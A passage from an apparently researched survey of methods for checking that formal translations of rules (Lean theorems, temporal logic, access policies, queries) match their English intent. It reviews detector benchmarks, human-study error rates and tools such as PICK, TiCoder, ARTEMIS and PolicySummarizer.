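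Mohammad and Sheikh tested fingerprints on DriftBench, a set of about 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements in which they had planted errors by fixed rules. With every method set to flag 3% of the faithful statements, fingerprints caught 89.6% of the errors, a direct judge 63.3%, and back-translation 58.9%. Flagging whatever the prover couldn't prove caught 41.2%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 41.2% as the figure for type checking, which caught only 11.4%, and its stated total of 2,183 pairs doesn't match its breakdown, which adds up to 2,132. On 384 translations with natural errors, fingerprints agreed with experts (a kappa of 0.77) almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.81), while the direct judge reached 0.58. The basic fingerprint method costs about 13 times as much as a direct judge, or 4 times as much with adaptively chosen probes.

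Back-translation did worse than the direct judge here, as it did in *Mathesis* and, narrowly, in its simple form in Monty's tests. The exception is claimcheck, whose prompts specify for both models which differences don't affect meaning. Without such guidance, a judge may well flag harmless changes of wording. The case for back-translation therefore depends on how carefully one sets up the comparison.

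One failure of the fingerprint method is more serious than the paper suggests. The English statement was that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, and the Lean version replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements needn't have inverses. Every probe gave the expected result. Mohammad and Sheikh class this as a difference of convention, on the grounds that the statement doesn't use the missing axioms. But it does need them, because the monoid version is false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b preserves addition and sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number. The translation had dropped a necessary assumption, and the fingerprint didn't show it. (A separate comparison of type signatures did flag the mismatch.)

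### Why planted errors flatter a detector

Planted errors let researchers test a detector on thousands of cases with known answers, but they tend to be easier to catch than real ones. In claimcheck's benchmark, 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle statements and 83% of the unfaithful Rocq ones are plain negations of the original. A translator seldom negates a theorem and is much more likely to drop a condition, so the scores on those two languages are weak evidence of how well a detector catches dropped conditions. The similar check on access-control rules described earlier caught a smaller share of the real errors than of the planted ones.

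A planted error is also usually the only one in its statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark built from 460 pairs in existing collections of formalized mathematics. Four experts matched each phrase of the English with the corresponding Lean and marked the defects. Of the 296 pairs they found unfaithful, 163 had two or more defects.

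One defect was in a Lean translation that appeared in an established benchmark as the correct answer. The original textbook theorem applies to vector spaces over both the real and the complex numbers, as the book explains some pages earlier, but the Lean version covered only the complex case.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models tested at finding defects. It judged whether a pair was faithful with a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful pairs), but its F1 for locating individual defects was only 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful pairs, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When a pair had exactly two defects, it found exactly one of them 68% of the time.

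The figures are compatible because one defect is enough for a verdict of "unfaithful". A benchmark with one planted error per statement can't distinguish finding one defect from finding them all. When a statement has several defects, fixing only the reported one leaves it unfaithful, so the user should run the check again after the repair.

Strict scoring accounts for some of the low numbers. The model had to select nearly the same words as the experts to get full credit, and it lost credit if it treated two neighbouring defects as one. But many of the misses were real. Astra had the relevant text but never connected it to 68.6% of the defects that depended on surrounding context.

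Feng and colleagues also removed the English context and stated assumptions from 146 pairs. For 85 of them, the translation was faithful under one reading of the remaining text and unfaithful under another, so the right answer was "undecidable". Astra gave that answer 28.2% of the time. It judged almost all of these pairs correctly when the reading was spelled out, so the mathematics wasn't the problem. For 52 of the 85, it judged both readings correctly when they were stated but always gave a definite verdict when they weren't. A judge comparing the deletion rule with its formula could likewise settle on one reading of "that deletion" without reporting the other.

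## How often people notice a changed meaning

No automated check catches every silent change in meaning, so a person often makes the final decision about whether a rule means what it should, and that person can approve a wrong rule for several reasons. Suppose a manager who wants a supervisor to approve every deletion is reviewing the Cedar policy with the extra line that lets administrators' agents do anything.

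The reader may misunderstand the constraint, for example by taking "permit … when approved" to ban all other deletions. She may understand each line but fail to foresee a consequence, such as an administrators' agent deleting a record without approval. Or she may see that this can happen but not compare it with what she intended, because the exception sounds normal for a policy. Most experiments have tested only one or two of these abilities, so they don't provide a single detection rate.

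### Misreading temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The researchers asked people to translate short formulas into English, to translate English into formulas, and to decide whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. A first round with 90 students supplied the questions. Three later groups, all with some training in the logic, then answered them:

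| Group | People | Wrong when reading formulas (%) | Wrong when writing formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers | 29 | 15 | 28 |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24 | 47 |

One recurring mistake was to confuse ordinary "until" with "weak until". In the questions about sequences, 29 of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 later ones read "red until blue" as if the blue light never had to come on. A reviewer could misread an "until" version of the deletion rule in the same way.

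Another recurring mistake concerned "always". A formula without it restricts only the starting moment, so "delete → approved" would allow the agent to delete without approval a second later. Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas, but when reading them, people more often assumed an "always" that wasn't there. This is a problem for review because a reader who fills in the missing operator will see a sensible rule and miss that the formula leaves later moments unrestricted.

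Even the researchers had trouble with "eventually". One task was to express that the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer required the light eventually to be on and then to stay off, which also allows it to flash several times first. Four of the researchers' formulas had this kind of error.

Writing formulas probably went worse than reading them because English leaves out details that a formula must specify. A sentence about a light rarely says "always" or exactly when a condition applies, so the writer has to decide both, while the formula shows the reader what was decided. It was also easier to appear to understand a formula when reading, because someone can translate it as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what "until" requires. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about sequences partly for this reason.

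The gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the 2021 study, 18 of the students' formulas were right under a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers hadn't intended. Not counting those as errors would lower the error rate from 47% to about 41%. The two directions also used different questions, and nobody could test a formula with a solver. Still, trained people misread about one in five short formulas, and an untrained manager would presumably do worse.

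### Judging what a constraint allows

Researchers often describe formal constraints as "interpretable" by people. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on anyone except their own authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then tested the claim themselves using signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical measurements to the usual operators.

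Most of the 62 participants came from the general public, and some came from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a map for a game of capture the flag and a constraint on the blue team's movements. For each case, they judged whether every plan that met the constraint would win, the constraint allowed plans that lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but approving every constraint would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

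The participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid constraints but usually wrong about constraints that allowed losing plans. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That would be like testing the deletion rule by checking that an approved deletion goes through, and never trying an unapproved one. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed Greenman's data and found a weaker version of the same pattern, in which students had more trouble recognising sequences that violated a formula than sequences that satisfied it.

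Participants' confidence was almost useless for detecting their mistakes. They were more confident when right than when wrong, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28).

Participants saw the raw formula in some cases, a decision tree in others, and in the rest an English version that spelled out every symbol and put each condition on its own indented line. The format made no significant difference, even though participants preferred the English. The English version was literal and kept every condition, so it could spare readers the difficulty of the symbols, but they still had to imagine every plan. A model's fluent summary might be easier to follow, or it might lose a condition, but the experiment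 didn't test either possibility.

One obvious remedy is to have people try out a constraint before they judge it. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people and a similar game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping away from its opponents. Each person judged ten constraints as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw routes that the constraint allowed, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the constraint.

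| Group | People assigned | Correct (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 17 | 62 | 20 |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 18 | 66 | 36 |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 16 | 67 | 40 |

The researchers separately analysed the other four people, who talked through their reasoning aloud, and excluded eight people who gave up. The overall score was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. With so few people, the 5-point gap between the first and last groups is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Drawing routes may therefore help somewhat, but it took roughly twice as long.

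In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the constraint, which suggests that the people who drew them had misunderstood it. But when a constraint was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rejected it. Those who approved it evidently understood it well enough to draw an allowed route, but didn't find an allowed route that loses.

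Part of this result may come from the design, because participants who wrongly approved had to draw only winning routes, which could be easier to draw. Approval is also easy to get wrong because one losing route is enough to show that not every route wins, even if a participant has drawn three winning ones. One participant seems to have understood this, and pictured the robot as "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

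This study did not reproduce the approval bias, since whether a constraint was valid did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Another study showed the bias clearly, and Greenman's data give it some support. I still expect it in ordinary reviews, where most rules are fine and approving is less work, but these experiments don't establish how large it is. People's confidence again did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

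### Why 45% and 65% aren't comparable

It is tempting to read the two scores as an improvement of 20 points, but the first test offered three answers and the second two, so random guessing would score 33% in one and 50% in the other. One common correction sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

(0.45 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.18

(0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

The correction isn't much better than the raw scores, because it assumes that people who don't know the answer pick each answer equally often. In the three-answer test, someone who approved everything would score about 50%, and someone who recognised a faulty constraint but named the wrong fault would lose the point. The tests also differed because Hurley and colleagues used longer constraints, with 43 to 97 symbols against 17 to 49, and left out the people who gave up.

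As with claimcheck's average scores, neither figure is the share of bad constraints that a reviewer would catch. Given 100 good constraints and 100 bad ones, a reviewer who approves 95 of the good ones and catches 35 of the bad ones is right 65% of the time, and so is a reviewer who approves 65 of the good ones and catches 65 of the bad ones.

### Accurate explanations and missing conditions

A reviewer who gets a good explanation in English doesn't need to read formulas. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested what people do with such an explanation. The model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran code for eight marketing analyses, then described its methods and results. The researchers checked each description by hand and corrected it where necessary, so readers had an accurate account of what the code did, and any flaw was in the analysis itself.

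Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience looked for shortcomings in an AI's work. The conditions strongly favoured finding them. Every task had a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

The ten people found many real flaws but found none of them consistently, and all ten missed some that could lead to a bad decision. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the model tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people noticed this, which takes no knowledge of statistics.

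Omissions were harder to spot. No participant named the factors the model should have added to a sales forecast, and most didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, a kind of factor marketing people know about. Readers can disagree with a wrong statement in front of them, but they have to recall a missing one from memory while the explanation draws their attention elsewhere.

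The deletion rule has the same problem. "Someone must have approved the deletion beforehand" is true of both the intended rule and the weaker one, so a manager who checks it word by word will agree with every word. Omissions are also a common error for models. Missing content was the largest category in Newcomb and Ochoa's count of errors in temporal logic, and the model that checked access-control rules missed three of the four that had lost a condition. The samples are small, but people and models both seem to miss omissions, which makes a human reviewer a less independent safeguard.

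Virk and Liu tried two changes with 18 new participants. They divided each explanation into steps, and in half of the cases also listed alternatives to the model's choices. Eight of nine people noticed the missing prices when given only the steps, compared with four of nine when also given alternatives. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13 by Fisher's exact test), and the alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

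Every analysis in these surveys had at least one flaw, so the surveys don't show how often people would reject a sound analysis. They may well also overstate how much people notice at work, where most reviewers get neither a warning on each page nor a bonus for objections.

### Confirming database queries

A database query is a formal text that selects rows, much as a policy selects requests. Researchers have long tried to let people confirm queries by reading them in English. In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018), 35 online workers each saw 20 questions about tables, with seven candidate queries per question. Fixed rules translated each query into English, and the screen highlighted the relevant cells. Workers had to choose the correct query or answer "none".

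Workers were right in 78.4% of the 700 cases, or about 549. The list contained a correct query in 392 cases, and workers chose it in 312 of them (80%). The other 237 or so correct answers were "none", given in the 308 cases where the list had no correct query. Based on these counts, workers accepted a query that didn't match the question in roughly 71 of those 308 cases (23%).

Always answering "none" would have scored 44%, so the workers did well. When they saw only the formal queries, though, they couldn't identify the correct ones. English helped far more here than in the capture-the-flag experiment, probably because each query did one thing to one small table, so workers who understood it had little left to figure out. In the game, people who understood a constraint still had to think through everything it allowed.

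Seeing the answer didn't always help. One question asked for the last year a team played in a certain league. A wrong candidate returned the earliest year with the team's best cup result, which happened to be the same year, so a reader had to notice that the description was about cups and not leagues.

Studies in which people repair queries give mixed results. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), every query shown to the 26 participants was wrong. They fixed 55% when editing the query directly and 56% with step-by-step English explanations, although half of them ranked the explanations as the most useful kind of help. The researchers excluded cases in which someone moved on without changing the query, which made up less than 10% of the data but most resemble mistakenly approving a query.

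The tool in *SQLucid* (2024) links each step of its explanation to the data and lets users edit the English to correct the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) report in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* that its 30 users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% with two earlier tools. Being able to see and change what each step did may have helped users more than the explanations did.

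Ipeirotis and Zheng ran an experiment with 20 people who knew SQL, the standard query language. Ten wrote queries by hand. The other ten described what they wanted to a system built on GPT-4o, and could read and edit its SQL. The GPT-4o group finished each query 31% faster but got only 46% of them right, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand (p = 0.08, so the gap may be due to chance). Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict a correct answer, though only 11 people had usable recordings, four of them in the GPT-4o group.

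### No experiment with planted errors in paraphrases

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how many planted errors people notice in model-written paraphrases of formal constraints. The closest case in actual use is *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a system for mathematics students. A model translated each step of a student's proof into Lean and then described the Lean version in English, so that the student could check whether the translation was right. A green mark appears when Lean verifies a step.

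Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18% of the students' incorrect steps, often because the system had silently corrected the mistake, and for 2% of the correct steps. Some students with a faulty step may therefore have seen a green mark beside a corrected version of their argument. To notice the change, they would have had to compare their own sentence closely with the translation even though the step was marked as correct. Guo and colleagues studied how 23 participants used the feedback to improve their proofs, and did not plant errors to see whether participants noticed them.

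People who can read the formal text sometimes do much better. In *AuXSpec* (2026), reviewers of 300 formal program specifications caught 12 of the 14 that turned out to have errors. For nine of those 12, a theorem about the faulty specification had already been proved. The rate of 12 out of 14 overstates how well the reviewers did, because most of the known errors were found only by their review. Attempts at proof had exposed five faulty specifications, and the reviewers caught three of them. Neither count includes errors that both methods missed.

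Each of the other studies can stand in for part of the missing experiment:

| Study | What it can stand in for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Greenman and colleagues | How people with training misread operators | Reviewers who see only English |
| Siu and colleagues; Hurley and colleagues | Foreseeing what a constraint allows | The reviewer's own intent, since the researchers set the goal |
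| Virk and Liu | Finding flaws and omissions through accurate English | Rules that permit or forbid, and errors in the explanation |
| *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* | Rejecting a wrong formal text through accurate English | Long policies with exceptions, and explanations by a model |
| Guo and colleagues | Checking a model's account of one's own words | How many errors people catch |

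Some inaccurate paraphrases hide the error completely, so even a careful reviewer who sees only the English can't catch it. The reviewer can stop a bad constraint only if the paraphrase reveals the error and the reviewer notices it. If paraphrases revealed 90% of errors and reviewers rejected 77% of those, as the online workers did with wrong queries, reviewers would stop about 69 bad constraints in 100. If the errors were omissions and reviewers noticed half of the revealed errors, they would stop 45 in 100.

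A direct experiment would have to measure both steps. It would need faithful constraints to count false alarms, unfaithful constraints with accurate paraphrases to count the errors readers miss, and unfaithful constraints whose paraphrases don't show the error. Readers could detect that last kind only with information beyond the paraphrase. Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 independent judgments of faulty constraints, and more if each person judges several. Separate rates for dropped conditions, reversed implications and misplaced exceptions would take about 100 judgments each.

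## Reviewing a constraint through examples and precise summaries

To check whether a formula is right, a reviewer has to work out everything it allows and compare that with what she wants. Software is much better at the first step. It can find concrete cases where two versions of a rule disagree, so that the reviewer only has to decide what should happen in each. It can also compute the whole set of requests that a policy allows and print a short description for the reviewer to compare with what she wants.

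### How PICK chooses between candidates

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that doesn't need to show its user a formula at all. It handles linear temporal logic, access policies and regular expressions, which are patterns that define acceptable strings of text, such as valid dates. It works as follows:

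1. The user describes the rule in English, and a model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four.
2. A program groups candidates that mean the same thing and treats each group as one.
3. The program computes two new cases on which the remaining candidates disagree. A case is a string for a regular expression, a sequence of events for temporal logic, and a request for a policy.
4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure", which has no effect.
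5. Each answer counts for or against every candidate. When the user accepts a case, candidates that allow it get an upvote and candidates that forbid it get a downvote. When the user rejects a case, candidates that allow it get a downvote and the others get nothing, so no candidate can win just because the user disliked its rivals.
6. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. PICK repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has one candidate with enough upvotes (one, by default) or no candidates.

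PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes, which allows for slips by the user. In early trials one downvote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. When too few cases separate two candidates, PICK lowers the threshold. If no candidate survives, the user can reword the request, and PICK applies her earlier answers to the new candidates.

### Three candidates for the deletion rule

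Suppose a model writes these three versions of the deletion rule:

- **A:** a supervisor must have approved the deletion of this record beforehand.
- **B:** anyone must have approved the deletion of this record beforehand.
- **C:** a supervisor must have approved the deletion of some record beforehand.

A manager who wants version A might see these cases:

| Round | Request | Her answer | Allowed by | Downvotes for A, B, C |
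|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete record 17, which an intern approved | reject | B | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | Delete record 17, after a supervisor approved deleting record 18 | reject | C | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Delete record 18, which the agent itself approved | reject | B | 0, 2, 1 |
| 2 | Delete record 18, after a supervisor approved deleting record 17 | reject | C | 0, 2, 2 |
| 3 | Delete record 17, which a supervisor approved yesterday | accept | A, B, C | 0, 2, 2 |
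| 3 | Delete record 17, which nobody approved | reject | none | 0, 2, 2 |

After the second round only A is left, but it has no upvotes, so PICK shows one case that A allows and one that it forbids. The manager accepts the first case, and A wins after a total of six questions about ordinary events in the office.

The result depends heavily on the candidates. Suppose the model had written only B and a version D, which accepts anyone's approval of any record. The two differ only when the approval was for a different record. The manager rejects two such requests, which eliminates D, and PICK then shows her a request that B allows. If a supervisor approved that request, she accepts it and B wins, even though B lets interns approve deletions. If an intern approved it, she rejects it, but B has only one downvote and can still win in the next round. Requiring more upvotes gives her more chances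 to notice the problem but doesn't guarantee that she will.

PICK searches for disagreements between candidates, so if they all share a mistake, it reveals the mistake only by chance. For example, none of the candidates above accounts for whether the supervisor later withdrew the approval. If the vocabulary has no term for withdrawal, no case can include it.

A more varied set of candidates helps. Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models, sampling one model repeatedly, or altering formulas by rules based on known human mistakes. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps several parses of an ambiguous instruction and turns each into a formula with a plausibility score. For the deletion rule, a program could produce B and C by dropping one condition at a time from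 A. Getting from B back to A is harder, because the program would need some hint that the approver's job matters.

### Better results, with many errors left

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on online workers with programming experience. For regular expressions and for access policies, they assigned 50 people to each of three conditions. The control group read the candidates and chose one, or answered that none was right. The other two groups judged cases in PICK, one with the candidates visible and the other with them hidden.

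| Task | Control (% correct) | PICK, candidates visible (% correct) | PICK, candidates hidden (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with "b" in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Valid dates (no candidate was right) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Policy for financial and legal documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46 | 68 | 66 |
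| Policy for firewalls and servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

The first four tasks used regular expressions. PICK's users did better than the control group in all 14 comparisons, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant. Four would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, all on the tasks about words and dates. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference.

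In the word task, 19 people in the control group chose an expression that accepts only words with an even number of letters. It wrongly rejects "aba", which has three letters and has "b" in its only even position. Thirteen members of the control group said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, but none of them solved both the word task and the date task.

PICK's users still got the word task wrong 28% to 40% of the time, and the access policies 30% to 40% of the time. On the policies, each PICK group was two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate, while the control group more often chose a subtly wrong policy. Eliminating every candidate is the safer error, because a user with no policy knows that something has gone wrong. But the same tendency may have inflated PICK's results on the date task, where eliminating every candidate was the right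 answer.

The conditions were also favourable. Except in the date task, a correct candidate was always available, and the English descriptions were clear. The policies were also short, but Prasad and colleagues argue that this helped the control group, because a request stays the same size however long the policy is.

For temporal logic, 50 people who weren't expected to know the notation attempted three tasks by judging sequences of coloured lights, and got 84 of 150 answers right (56%). People with training had scored 43% and 44% on the same tasks in two earlier studies. Most of the advantage came from one task, which was to express that the red light is on in exactly one state. Researchers also made mistakes on this task in the experiments on reading formulas. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two tasks.

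The trained people had to write their formulas, while PICK's users only had to judge cases, and the right formula was always among the candidates. The comparison therefore shows that untrained people can often pick out a correct formula that already exists. Users who succeeded judged a median of 8 cases with three candidates, 16 with seven, and 14 with nine.

### Confirming tests of a program

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to Python programs in a tool called TiCoder. No general procedure can find an input on which two arbitrary programs give different outputs. TiCoder therefore has a model write tests, runs every candidate program on them, and ranks tests higher the more evenly they split the programs. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. If two programs pass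 and three fail, the score is 2/3, and if all five pass, it is 0. The user answers that a test should pass, should fail, or that the behaviour is undefined, as for the square root of −4.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, four of which had bugs. Participants were right 40% of the time when they had no tests to judge and 84% of the time when they confirmed or rejected proposed tests, a significant improvement. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%.

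In one task, the function had to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply one wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have objected if the tool had proposed 3. But in another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them.

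In TiCoder, one wrong answer from the user eliminates every correct program. The tool's results on large benchmarks don't reflect this risk because they come from a simulated user that takes each answer from the correct program. With that user, GPT-4's first choice was right on 82% of one set of problems after one question, up from 67% with none. The researchers treat such figures as an upper limit on what real users would gain. Lahiri notes that the approved tests can also catch later changes that break the program.

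### Smaller pieces and fewer questions

An earlier approach asks people to check a formula piece by piece. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) had a model link each phrase of a sentence to a fragment of temporal logic. The user could correct these fragments before the model tried again. One sentence read "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant that b holds immediately or one step later, but the model's formula required b exactly two steps later. Once the user corrected that fragment, the model got the whole formula right.

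Five experts supplied 36 difficult sentences. Codex translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after corrections to the fragments. This shows that the method can repair a formula when someone already knows what it should mean, but not how often a reviewer would notice a wrong fragment. The reviewer also needs to read temporal logic to check one.

In nl2spec, the model still had to assemble the pieces into the full formula. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) used a program with fixed rules to assemble them, so nobody had to check the full formula. The method was used to formalize a protocol that lets parts of a computer chip exchange data. For one component, a person reviewed 96 small translations, corrected 18 formulas and changed how the model had divided up the text in 11 cases.

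*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, which lets a reviewer check a requirement in small pieces, using examples that distinguish between possible readings. A model divides the requirement into phrases and offers several readings of each in a restricted form of English that has an exact translation into temporal logic. The reviewer first confirms that the phrases preserve the whole requirement, then accepts or rejects short sequences of events, each of which concerns only one phrase where possible. For a requirement about an autopilot, for example, some sequences concern only when the aircraft should pull up.

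ARTEMIS looks for sequences that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer eliminates about half. With 1,000 candidates, perfect halving takes about ten questions (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), while a method that compares candidates in pairs may need up to 999. On 218 real requirements, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 sequences, while an older tool that compares pairs needed up to 93. But on average, ARTEMIS needed only 1.74 times fewer sequences.

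These numbers come from a simulated user who always answered according to an expert's formula. If a real reviewer misjudged 5% of sequences, she would get all 11 right only 57% of the time, and a single mistake can eliminate the correct candidate. Prasad and colleagues designed PICK to ask more questions than it needs so that it can tolerate a mistake, because people misjudge cases and aren't always sure what they want.

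Mendoza and colleagues also measured how often the candidates include no correct formula. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to 1,000 formulas for each requirement. For 14.2% of the requirements, about 31 of the 218, none of the formulas matched any reading that the experts considered plausible. The researchers added the experts' formulas before testing the questions, but an ordinary user would not have these. Current models would probably fail on fewer requirements.

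The first step in ARTEMIS also has a weakness, because it relies on the reviewer to notice lost phrases, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that people are bad at noticing omissions. If the model leaves out "by a supervisor" and the reviewer doesn't notice, none of the later questions will be about supervisors. The researchers describe this check as simple reading comprehension and leave it out of their measure of effort.

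### An exact summary with a readable surface

Judging example cases works well when someone is still writing a rule. An administrator who inherits a policy may prefer to see everything it allows. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer for this purpose. In their round-trip experiment, they found that models explain policies better than they predict individual decisions.

A program first converts the policy into an automaton, a kind of abstract machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. It keeps only the part that names files or other resources and turns this into a regular expression. The expression is exact but often unreadable. For the musician's policy described earlier, it had more than 4,000 characters. A model then writes a shorter expression, and the program counts how many names, up to a fixed length, fit each one:

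similarity = (names that fit both expressions) ÷ (names that fit at least one)

The user sees the short version if its similarity reaches a threshold she sets, and the exact version otherwise. For the musician's policy, the short version described the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another, and its similarity was 1.0.

On 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the average similarity was 0.93. The average could suggest that a typical description is slightly off, but most were perfect and some were useless:

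| Similarity | Policies | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 689 | 92.4 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 23 | 3.1 |
| 0, or close to it | 34 | 4.6 |

A similarity threshold filters out useless descriptions, but the reader must then read the long expression. A description that scores well but omits something important is a harder problem. The similarity measure gives every possible file name equal weight, whether or not the file exists and however sensitive it is. Suppose a policy allows access to a folder of logs and a file called payroll.csv, but the short description mentions only the logs. If names can have up to 100 characters, roughly 10¹⁸⁸ possible names begin with "logs/", so omitting payroll.csv changes the similarity by about one part in 10¹⁸⁸.

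Long names also dominate the count. With 95 printable characters, almost 99% of all strings of up to 100 characters are exactly 100 characters long. A description that was correct only for those strings would score close to 0.99, even if it was wrong about every file name anyone is likely to use.

Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.0 when the stakes are high. At that threshold, the program would catch the missing payroll file only if it compared the two counts as whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic would round the ratio to 1. Testing directly whether the two expressions are equivalent would avoid the problem.

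Even a perfect score covers only resources, although the researchers say the method could also cover users, actions and conditions. For the deletion rule, the summary would list the records that someone can delete in some circumstances. That list is the same whether approval must come from a supervisor or can come from anyone, so the summary would not reveal that "supervisor" was missing.

### What the user study measured

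Forty-one graduate students and current or former software engineers tried PolicySummarizer on two tasks. In the first, they listed everything an overly permissive policy allowed and gave an example from outside the intended folder. In the second, they compared two versions of a policy and listed what had been added and removed. Everyone did each task first with the raw policy text and then with the tool.

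| Question | Raw text | With PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything allowed | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Give an example outside the folder | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| List what was added | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| List what was removed | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

All the improvements were statistically significant except the one on the second question. Some of the gain must come from practice, since participants had already seen each policy once. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the last result to at most about 70%, assuming that half of the people who were wrong at first would have corrected themselves on a second look.

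The largest gain, from 39% to 93%, came from a question where the two policies looked different but allowed the same requests, so the correct answer was "nothing". This result shows that the tool can stop people from imagining changes that didn't happen. The researchers describe it as better fault detection, but the task contained no fault. As they acknowledge, a solver that proves two policies equivalent could have given the same answer without a summary, although it wouldn't describe a change if there were one.

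Participants in the study also didn't have to decide whether a policy matched their own intention. An exact summary helps a reader learn what a policy allows, but she still has to notice if it allows something it shouldn't. The summary is also a regular expression, and many people misread those, as PICK's control group showed.

### When each method applies

PICK needs a language in which software can always decide whether two constraints differ and can produce an example when they do. Regular expressions and linear temporal logic qualify, and so do many access policies once the number of users and resources is limited. First-order logic in general doesn't, and neither do database queries or ordinary programs. Tests in the style of TiCoder still work for programs, but two candidates may differ even if no test separates them.

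The cases must also be small enough for a reviewer to judge. An access request mentions only a user, an action, a resource and a few facts. For a database query, the reviewer would have to judge a table of results or a total computed from thousands of rows, which is one reason Prasad and colleagues left queries out. Cases should also be possible in practice, since a reviewer can't say much about an event that never happens. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a framework that can ask only about sequences feasible in a given environment. In an office where only supervisors can enter approvals, the framework could skip the question about the intern.

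PolicySummarizer suits a reviewer who already has a policy and wants to know everything it permits or what an edit would change. It doesn't need several candidates, so it can reveal an unwanted permission that every candidate in PICK would have shared. It is a poor choice for rules about the order of events or about who gave an approval. Checking sub-translations makes most sense when the requirement is long and technical and the reviewer can read the notation, particularly if there is a finished design to test the formula against.

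Reviewing every rule through examples may take too long. At 14 cases per rule and 20 seconds per case, one rule takes nearly five minutes, and a policy of 88 rules like the one for medical records takes almost seven hours. Few reviewers would stay careful for that long. They could instead review cases only for rules whose candidates disagree about something important, and use an exact comparison to check later edits.

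## Approving constraints on AI systems from a model's paraphrase

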